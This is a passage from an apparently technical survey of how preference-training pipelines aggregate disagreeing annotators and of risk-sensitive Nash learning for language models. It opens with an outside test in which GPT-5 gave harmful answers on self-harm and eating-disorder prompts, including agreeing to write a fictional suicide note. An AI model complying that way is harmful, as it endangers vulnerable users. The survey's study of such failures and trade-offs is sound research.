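An outside test later in 2025 was less favourable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each. Quinn reports that the prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. The group classed 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) as harmful. According to Futurism, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 agreed.

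That example suggests a possible drawback of moving away from refusals: a model that looks for a safe way to help may help when it should not. However, the test is weak evidence that safe-completion training was responsible. The models differ in many other ways, and the 9-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points if the answers are treated as independent. The test also focused on subjects that Yuan and colleagues' categories do not mention, so it does not directly contradict their results.

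OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect an early October update to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. LLM judges graded the accompanying safety tests, which compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model. Such a large improvement within two months suggests that the first version of GPT-5 did have serious gaps in this area, even though its training already rewarded both helpfulness and safety.

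## Combining the verdicts of several judges

In OpenAI's human test of safe-completions, three to five reviewers assessed each pair of answers. A developer who collects several verdicts needs a rule for turning them into one result or one training label. Suppose four reviewers prefer o3's detailed answer about the firing circuit and a fifth prefers GPT-5's cautious one. If the fifth reviewer misread an answer, the developer should correct for the mistake. If the fifth reviewer read both answers carefully and worries more about the risk, the verdict is information about what people want. Any rule for combining verdicts has to make an assumption about how often dissent is an error rather than a difference in values.

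### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections of human comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each compared by three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

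The researchers then read samples of these divided pairs and labelled the likely causes. One pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
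| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve personal taste or unclear requests, and that it is therefore wrong to treat dissent as noise. The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests, because almost any two answers differ in length or formatting, so a reader can find a plausible cause for a disagreement even when an annotator clicked the wrong button.

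The results on automated judges are better supported. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed, and 1.22 points when they were divided. An LLM judge named a winner for 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they were divided. When annotators were divided over whether to comply or refuse, the LLM judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A preference win rate from such a judge would penalise a cautious model on requests where people disagree about the right response.

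Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so that a high variance can indicate a divisive answer. On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred answer about as accurately as a standard reward model (66.4% and 66.3%). Given one pair of answers that people disagreed about and one that they agreed about, it identified the disputed pair about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. A developer could use the variance to choose pairs for closer study, but it is too inaccurate to replace asking several people.

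A judge's dissent may also come from having no settled opinion, rather than from an error or a difference in values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot based on how the question was asked. They argue that developers should check whether annotations measure a real preference before deciding how to combine them.

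### Five ways to handle the same disagreements

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how different ways of handling disagreement between raters change a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people, almost all living in the United States or Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety filters had written to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. On average, three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed by at least one point in 85% of cases.

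Ratings differed between some groups. The paper reports that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure compares odds, not probabilities. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity, a comparable man has a chance of about 45%. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, according to the regression tables in the extended version of the paper (2025). Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal (Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group), so a developer can't rely on one woman to represent women or one conservative to represent conservatives.

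The researchers used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

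Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains information about safety that majority voting discards. However, averaging the ratings also removes individual views, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

Majority voting may have produced a weak result because of ties. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke these ties at random. Majority voting would therefore often have amounted to picking one person's rating, which may be why those two methods performed so similarly. The raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so the unanimous set would have contained only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, and its poor result may come mostly from a lack of data.

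The study measured success using toxicity judgments from GPT-4o-mini. The dissenting participants were not asked whether they preferred the models trained on every rating, so the study can't establish that those models served them better.

### Predicting individual evaluators

If dissent were pure noise, a person's past verdicts would not help predict their next one. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to make such predictions with LLMs in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They collected 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained annotators on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each quality, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs of answers each, choosing one of the answers or "neutral".

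The LLM received between one and eight of a person's earlier verdicts. Some versions also included the person's spoken reasons, recorded while they watched a replay of their own work, or a log of what they clicked on and how long they spent reading. The LLM then predicted whether the person would prefer one answer in a new pair and, if so, which one. The researchers tested it on 60 unseen verdicts per person.

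Personal examples improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the same kind of LLM judge without examples. The spoken reasons helped most, while the reading logs often made predictions worse. Some of the improvement may come from having any examples of the task, not specifically personal ones, since the comparison judge saw none. The 9.9-point gain is the best result from many combinations of model, data and number of examples.

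People who often chose "neutral" were harder to predict, especially on helpfulness. Among people who judged both qualities, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73). A stable difference between two annotators may therefore reflect how they use the scale rather than what they value. People who disagreed with the consensus were also harder to predict, so a developer who replaced a human panel with simulated evaluators would risk losing dissenting views first.

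### Majority panels

If dissent is mostly error, voting is a good remedy. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent. A majority misses an answer only if at least two judges miss it, which happens with probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

If three judges each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. If the three judges are identical, they miss the same answers and the vote still misses 10%.

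Real panels fall between these extremes because judges, like the reward models in an ensemble, make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of harmful answers. If all three miss the same 5% and their other misses are independent, the majority vote misses about 5.8%.

Majority voting among independent judges increases the error rate when each judge is wrong more than half the time. For example, if each of three judges misses 60% of cases of a subtle kind of harm, their majority vote misses 65%. This could happen with dual-use requests if most judges lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous detail.

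The number of votes needed to flag an answer also affects the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Suppose each judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the judges' errors are independent.

| Votes needed to flag an answer | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
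| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

If a developer trains a policy to avoid flagged answers, the policy will learn to avoid many harmless answers under the one-vote rule, while many harmful ones will go unpunished under the unanimous rule. A majority is a reasonable default when both mistakes are about equally bad, but a developer worried about weapons might accept the one-vote rule's false alarms.

### When votes go round in a circle

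Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking when there are more than two answers. Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C as follows.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If a developer compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If the developer starts with B and C, A wins, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons.

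For the firing-circuit request, A could be the full calculation, B a checklist for a supplier and C a refusal. Judge 1 values usefulness. Judge 2 wants to avoid the details but likes the checklist. Judge 3 would rather refuse, but thinks that a user who gets any help should get complete instructions because a partial answer might cause an accident. Majority preferences could not form a cycle if every judge had a favourite point on a scale from cautious to open and, on either side of it, preferred answers closer to that point. Judge 3 does not fit this pattern because they rank B, the middle answer, last.

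A reward model trained on these nine comparisons does not show the cycle. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward. It therefore predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of winning in any pair, although 67% of the judgments on each pair favor one answer. The same problem can arise with a single evaluator who scores answers on helpfulness, safety and brevity and prefers whichever answer in a pair scores higher on at least two of the three.

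### Mild preferences and serious objections

Counting votes also ignores how strongly raters feel. Suppose 70 of 100 raters find the detailed answer slightly better than the cautious one, while 30 consider the detailed answer seriously harmful. The detailed answer wins the vote 70 to 30. But if a slight preference counts as 1 point and a serious objection as −5, its total is 70 − 150 = −80, and the cautious answer should win.

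A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only the 70% preference rate, so it loses the same information. Training with a weak KL penalty can then make the policy give the detailed answer almost every time.

Asking judges how strongly they prefer a response preserves some of this information. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, models trained on five-point toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for models trained on agree-or-disagree versions of the same ratings. But the agree-or-disagree versions left out neutral ratings, so they also had less data.

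Strength ratings are hard to combine because people use the scale differently. One person's "strongly agree" may mean the same as another's "agree", and a rater who always uses the ends of the scale has more influence on an average. Raters who know this can exaggerate. A developer can limit the effect by rescaling each person's ratings to the same spread, but this would also shrink the ratings of someone who really finds many answers dangerous.

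### Weighting labels by how likely they are to be right

Voting gives a careful annotator no more influence than a careless one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while training the policy. They assume that every pair has one true preference, which an annotator reports correctly with probability $\eta$ and reverses otherwise. Training repeats four steps:

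1. For each label, use the current policy to calculate $p$, the probability that the answer the annotator chose is truly the preferred one. With DPO, this is the Bradley-Terry probability from the policy's implied rewards.
2. Combine $p$ with the annotator's reliability to estimate the probability that the label is right:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

3. Retrain the policy with the loss $-w\log p-(1-w)\log(1-p)$, which treats the label as correct with weight $w$ and as reversed with weight $1-w$.
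4. Set the annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels.

In practice, the method updates the reliabilities gradually after each small batch of data, since going through the whole dataset for each update would be slow.

Suppose the policy gives the detailed firing-circuit answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and an annotator has a reliability of 0.9. The annotator's label is 96% likely to be right if they chose the detailed answer and 77% likely if they chose the cautious one. If the policy's probability for the detailed answer later rose to 95%, the cautious label would be 32% likely to be right.

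Cao and colleagues say that a low $w$ reverses training, pushing the policy towards the answer the annotator rejected. With DPO, however, the force of each label is proportional to $w-p$, which is negative only when the annotator's reliability is below one half, so only then does training move away from the annotator's choices. In the example, the unpopular label still pulls the policy towards the cautious answer, but with a force of 0.27 instead of the 0.95 in ordinary DPO.

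The researchers applied RE-PO to DPO and three related methods, IPO, SimPO and CPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a stronger model. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. *Label smoothing*, a simpler remedy, treats every label as slightly uncertain.

| Base model and method | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
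|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, IPO | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, CPO | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight cases and label smoothing in six. The largest gain, seven points for Mistral with DPO, depends on the settings. Changing the starting reliability from 0.9 to 0.75 or 0.99 cut the win rate from 35.5% to about 31%, still above the standard method's 28.5%. The seven-point gain may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers compared settings on the same benchmark.

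The training data did not record who made each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one annotator. These results therefore don't show whether RE-PO can tell good annotators from bad ones. The gains must come from giving less weight to labels that were improbable under the policy. Some of those labels were clearly wrong. In one example, the request was to classify a text about a film by writing a single number. The response labeled as better gave the right number but then added a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO estimated a 4% chance that this label was right.

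MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Most annotators ended with a reliability close to 1, but a minority, whom Cao and colleagues describe as noisy, had much lower scores.

### A consistent minority can look like noise

The annotators with low reliability may have been careless or may have had good reasons to disagree with the policy. RE-PO cannot distinguish these cases because it rates labels by how well they fit the policy's current preferences, which come largely from the majority.

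Suppose a policy is 95% confident about every pair in a dataset. One annotator agrees with it on the 80% of pairs that are everyday requests but disagrees on the 20% that are dual-use, always choosing the more cautious answer. RE-PO would estimate this annotator's reliability at 0.83. Under its formula, each dissenting label would have a 21% chance of being correct, and it would have about one-sixth of the influence it has in ordinary DPO. An annotator who clicked the wrong answer at random on 20% of pairs would get the same reliability and the same weights. The cautious annotator would keep nearly full influence on everyday requests but lose most of it on dual-use requests.

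Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the policy already predicts the true preferences perfectly. When they reversed random labels in copies of a dataset, the estimates closely tracked the amount of noise. Both results concern errors relative to a single set of true preferences. If two groups want different things, the proof's starting assumption already means treating one group's preferences as the true ones.

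The objection matters most for safety, where a minority may see a harm that others don't recognise. It matters less for some other disagreements. Few people would defend the label on the film text, and a minority that prefers bullet points loses little when a policy writes paragraphs.

### Learning only from agreement

A developer could avoid deciding which judge is right by training only on pairs of answers where the judges agree. *From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) used a language model to write 10,000 open-ended requests and had GPT-4o answer each one twice. The two answers were usually of similar quality. Two reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, then each picked the better answer. They agreed on 63% of pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

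The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B, a small model, on different sets of labels. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and an LLM judge scores the responses to them.

| Training labels | Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 37.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Random winners | 10,000 | 43.0% | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Skywork-Reward | 10,000 | 48.2% | 64.6% | 56.4% |
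| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 49.3% | 60.0% | 54.7% |
| Both judges agree | 6,000 | 52.2% | 59.5% | 55.9% |

Training on pairs where the judges agreed gave about the same average result as training on the better single judge's labels, with 40% less data. With equal amounts of data, the agreed pairs scored nearly four points higher than the single judges' labels. Even random labels improved the starting model, so part of every gain comes from training on GPT-4o's answers, whichever one the label favours.

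This result seems to conflict with the study by Ali and colleagues, where unanimous labels worked worst. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Requiring two judges to choose the same answer from each pair kept 60% of the pairs, while requiring exact agreement on a five-point scale kept only about 15% of the answers. Yin and Shi's judges were also reward models, which may agree because they learned from similar data.

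Training on agreement has a more basic drawback when helpfulness and safety conflict. If one judge assesses helpfulness and the other safety, they agree only when the same answer wins on both. This would exclude the comparison between o3's and GPT-5's firing-circuit answers, along with the other pairs that could train a policy to balance helpfulness and safety. The policy would still have to answer such requests, with no direct guidance from the judges.

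### Estimating agreement and reliability together

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO). RGPO compares annotators with each other before training begins, whereas RE-PO compares each label with the policy.

RGPO assumes that each pair of answers has a true result, which is that the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. For each annotator, it estimates how often that person gives each verdict for each true result. If someone tends to declare ties when others see a winner, it can therefore give that person's ties less weight. The method alternates between estimating the true results from these rates and the rates from the true results, until both stop changing. It then discards the pairs it estimates to be ties.

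The remaining pairs get a weight based on how far the annotators agree. Let $P$ be the share of the vote for one answer, after weighting annotators by reliability and leaving out ties. The agreement score and the training weight are

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),\qquad \tilde s=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big).$$

A unanimous vote gives $s=1$ and an even split gives $s=0$. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, $s$ is only 0.03, but with $\lambda=1$ the training weight is still 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote. A closely contested pair therefore has more than half the influence of an undisputed one, and the method filters out disagreement mainly by declaring ties.

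RGPO raised the share of ties from 12% under simple aggregation to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2. Training Llama-3-8B on the remaining MultiPref pairs raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. The AlpacaEval figure was 37.5% without the agreement weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels and dropping ties.

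The gains were not universal. For Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. On HelpSteer2, SimPO reduced Llama's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%, still below the untrained model's rate.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all the ratings listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Improvements on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that RGPO can recognise unreliable people. Among MultiPref's annotators, those with the lowest estimated reliabilities had mostly labelled very few pairs, which makes those estimates uncertain.

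Huang and colleagues say that their "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be the only correct answer, but it is still the target in training. Their experiments use the same two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, where many disagreements seemed to come from taste. The experiments also use only the helpfulness ratings, so the results don't show how RGPO would affect a minority with stricter views on safety.

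Declaring a tie is at least gentler than declaring the minority wrong. When reliable annotators are evenly divided, RGPO can drop the pair so that it doesn't change the policy. But a dissenting group of 20% would rarely benefit, because the method would usually pick a winner and train towards it.

### Evidence that separates errors from values

A developer can test whether a dissenting annotator is careless by asking the same questions again. Suppose two annotators each disagree with the majority on 20% of pairs, one through random mistakes and the other on principle. Once they have had time to forget their verdicts, the developer shows each of them ten of the pairs on which they dissented. The careless annotator should repeat about two of the ten dissenting verdicts, and the principled one nearly all. Swapping the order of the answers and rewording the question would also help identify annotators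 who have no settled view.

The pattern of an annotator's dissent can also help distinguish carelessness from a different view of safety. Random mistakes should occur on all kinds of request, while disagreements about safety should occur mostly on risky ones. A developer could estimate each annotator's reliability separately for everyday, dual-use and malicious requests. An annotator with 98% reliability on everyday requests and 10% on dual-use ones is probably not careless. Correctly predicting that annotator's verdicts on new requests would be further evidence of this, especially if the predictions relied on their stated reasons and not just on how often they choose "neutral".

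Annotators can dissent consistently because they repeat a misunderstanding, as well as because they hold different values. An annotator might believe that an ordinary battery voltage is a dangerous secret, or not know that a chemical is toxic. The developer can give both sides the missing facts, or ask an expert to explain the risk, and then collect new verdicts. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably about facts. If it remains after everyone agrees on what the answer would enable, it is more likely to be about how much risk is acceptable.

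Developers can also screen for carelessness without looking at anyone's opinions. Ali and colleagues included questions that told participants which option to select, set a minimum completion time, and looked for people who gave the same rating to everything. Together these checks removed about a quarter of recruits. Annotators who pass such checks may still make mistakes, but the checks don't exclude anyone for holding an unusual view.

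Once a developer has good evidence of a stable minority view among the judges, reliability weights are not a suitable way to handle it. The developer could instead keep every verdict and train on the actual split, offer different policies to different users, or give extra protection to the group that the policy serves worst. These choices can lead to different models even when everyone agrees on what each group wants.

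## Training for the worst case instead of the average

Suppose five judges compare each of two answers with a rival model's answer. The *steady* answer wins with probability 0.6 under every judge. The *divisive* answer wins with probability 0.75 under four judges and never wins under the fifth. Both average 0.6, so training on the average favors neither. A developer who wants to protect the people a policy serves worst would choose the steady answer, and needs a training objective that favors it.

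### Measuring the bad cases

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes. If $Z$ is an outcome for which higher is better and $\alpha$ is the fraction,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the threshold between the worst cases and the rest. With five judges, the worst fifth is a single judge, so CVaR is 0.6 for the steady answer and 0 for the divisive one.

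*Entropic risk* uses every outcome but gives the bad ones more influence:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\tau(Z)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau Z}\big].$$

As the strength $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $\tau$ grows, it approaches the single worst outcome.

| Measure | Steady answer | Divisive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Entropic, strength 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
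| Entropic, strength 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Entropic, strength 10 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0.60 | 0.00 |

At strength 5, the fifth judge's verdict has 91% of the marginal influence on the divisive answer's value, compared with 20% in an average.

Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to both measures. Horwitz and colleagues, who use these measures to train language models, give a general definition of such measures that mixes two sign conventions. One condition requires a measure to fall when outcomes improve and another requires it to rise, so no measure can satisfy both. Their formulas for CVaR and entropic risk follow the convention used here.

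### Nash learning from human feedback

A risk measure needs a range of outcomes, and a reward model gives each answer only one number. Horwitz and colleagues therefore build on *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a preference model that reads two answers together and returns $P(y\succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. The aim is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent,

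$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,V(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $V$ is the average preference win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$.

Training for the worst case handles the voting cycle from earlier, in which two-thirds of judges preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of comparisons to one that always gives C. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. The Bradley-Terry rewards for the three answers are equal here, so training on them would not change a policy that nearly always gives A.

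With a KL penalty, the solution satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y''\sim\pi^*}\big[P(y\succ y'')\big]\Big).$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a reward model, except that an answer's average win rate against the policy's own answers replaces its reward. Because the policy appears on both sides of the formula, developers approach the solution through *self-play*. The policy writes several answers, a judge compares them with one another, and an update makes the frequent winners more likely. If one answer wins 70% of its comparisons and another wins 50%, then with $\beta=0.1$ the update's target odds of the first over the second are $e^{0.2/0.1}=7.4$ times those in the reference model.

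Simple self-play can cycle because each change in the policy changes which answers win. *Extragradient* methods reduce this cycling by taking a trial step, rerunning the comparisons with the resulting policy, and using those results to update the original policy.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

An average win rate can hide rivals that an answer almost never beats. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average in the formula with a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$:

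$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{R}_{y''\sim\pi^*}\big[P(y\succ y'')\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the opening figures described five equally common rival answers instead of five judges. If those rivals stayed fixed and $\beta=0.1$, ordinary Nash learning would leave the odds between the steady and divisive answers unchanged. Entropic risk at strength 5 would multiply the odds in favour of the steady answer by about 19, and CVaR over the worst fifth would multiply them by about 400.

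It is not obvious that self-play still works here. In an ordinary preference game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single policy can play both sides. Under a risk measure, the players' values no longer add up to a constant. For example, if a coin flip decides a contest, each player's average over the worst half of outcomes is 0, so their values add up to 0 instead of 1.

Both players face the same problem. The second player's payoff can be written as its chance of winning or as minus its chance of losing, and the two differ by exactly 1. Adding a constant to every outcome shifts the risk measure by that constant, so it doesn't change which answer is best. The researchers prove that the game has one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, so developers need to train only one model.

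They also prove that training converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the distortion that the risk measure introduces. If the penalty is weaker, the policy can keep cycling. Another result bounds the error from limited data, but for entropic risk the bound contains a factor of $e^{4\tau}$. At $\tau=10$, the best setting in their experiments, that factor is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful there.

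### Estimating risk from a few samples

In practice, a developer compares each answer with only a few rivals, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. The divisive answer has a true entropic value of 0.30 at strength 5. An estimate from a single random rival is the win probability against that rival, so it averages 0.60 and contains no information about risk. With eight rivals, the number used in the main experiments, the estimate averages 0.37. Longer training does not remove this bias.

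Horwitz and colleagues add a second learner that keeps a running estimate of the bias, based on how much the sampled outcomes vary. This learner adapts faster than the policy, and the policy's updates subtract its estimate. They describe the pair as a Stackelberg game, with the policy as leader and the bias estimate as follower. For entropic risk, the remaining bias shrinks with the square of the number of samples rather than with the number itself. In a small simulated game, the correction reduced the final squared error about fiftyfold with 15 samples per step but made little difference with 130.

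For CVaR, they propose learning the threshold $\eta$ alongside the policy. At any fixed threshold, the formula for CVaR is an ordinary average, which a sample estimates without bias. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of Nash Equilibria in Risk-Averse Games*, point out that estimates of CVaR's gradient from a finite sample are generally biased, so this approach depends on finding a good threshold. Horwitz and colleagues do not include the bias-tracking learner in their comparison of language-model methods, and its benefit for language models is untested.

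### Three win rates on PKU-SafeRLHF

The researchers trained versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The preference judge, which they call an LLM judge, is a language model trained to compare answers using general preference data and PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels. They used a cost model from the PKU project to judge safety in the tests but did not use it in training.

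Each trained model faced eight opponents: the starting model, four copies of it with more or less randomness, and three other small chat models. Every model wrote four answers per prompt. The four test sets contained 100 random prompts, 100 prompts on which the preference and safety labels conflicted, 100 prompts associated with severe harm, and 136 associated with mild harm.

Horwitz and colleagues report that, on the random prompts, two risk-adjusted versions matched or beat ordinary self-play on all three win rates. Safety improved by 1 to 3 percentage points, with no significant loss in preference. The entropic version's combined win rate was 82.2% against the starting model and 99.2% against one of its copies, presumably a very random one. Its preference and safety win rates against the starting model must therefore each be at least 82.2%.

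The risk-adjusted versions were also more consistent. When they answered the same prompt several times, the variance in each of the three win rates was roughly a third to a fifth of that for the starting model and for EGPO, an existing extragradient method. This consistency could be useful in a safety-sensitive product, although a model that gave the same refusal every time would also be consistent.

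As a harder test, the researchers averaged the combined win rate over the worst eighth of the prompts in each set. The ± figures are the spread they report.

| Training | Random | Conflicting labels | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5 ± 1.6 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 2.4 ± 1.7 |
| Ordinary self-play, one rival | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
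| Entropic, strength 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, strength 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| Entropic, strength 5, extragradient | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

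Horwitz and colleagues say that the advantage appears in all four sets at once, but it does so only for entropic risk at strength 10. Of the 20 results for risk-adjusted training, 12 are higher than ordinary self-play's, seven are lower and one is equal. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13, and most of the differences are small compared with the reported spread.

### Did robustness cost anything?

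The paper's main claim is robustness "without a performance tax". The table cannot establish this, because the risk-adjusted models were trained with eight rival answers at a time and the ordinary model with one. Comparing an answer with more rivals gives a less noisy estimate of its quality, which should help any method.

The results suggest a general improvement. On random prompts, the strength-10 model's combined win rate over the worst quarter of prompts was 6.6 points higher than ordinary self-play's. That rate was 61.9% of the model's average over all prompts, compared with 55.6% for ordinary self-play. Both comparisons can be right only if the average was higher too. Caution about bad matchups may have caused part of that increase, but the extra rivals may have as well.

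In a fairer comparison in the appendix, ordinary self-play also has eight rivals, and on random prompts it is "largely indistinguishable" from the risk-adjusted versions. According to the appendix, the ordinary eight-rival models and a method that weights prompts by severity had the highest average safety and combined win rates. This is hard to reconcile with the 1-to-3-point safety gain in the main text, and it means that risk adjustment could slightly reduce performance.

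In the sets with conflicting labels and severe harm, the risk-adjusted models kept more of their safety and combined win rates on difficult prompts than the ordinary eight-rival models did, while the preference win rates stayed close. This is the study's best evidence that the risk measure itself helped, but it comes from one small base model and a few hundred prompts, and none of the three win rates directly measures over-refusal of harmless requests.

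### Risk over rivals is not risk over judges

In these experiments, the risk measure applies to rival answers, and the preference model has already averaged over annotators before it returns $P(y\succ y'')$. If the divisive answer averages 0.6 across the five judges against every rival, its CVaR over rivals is also 0.6, and training treats it the same as the steady answer, despite the fifth judge's objection.

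The framework allows developers to apply the risk measure to annotators or groups instead, or within each group and then across groups. The closest method in the experiments is the severity-weighted one, which gives prompts fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 across four categories, from safe to severe harm. Because the weights are fixed, it isn't a worst-case method. A variant applies CVaR across those categories, but neither version treats judges as the source of risk.

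The tests also provide little evidence of how the models would perform with other judges, because the same preference judge was used in training and testing. That judge and the cost model had also both learned from the same project's safety labels. Horwitz and colleagues list it as an open question whether risk-sensitive training can correct for a judge's systematic errors.

### Robust Nash Alignment

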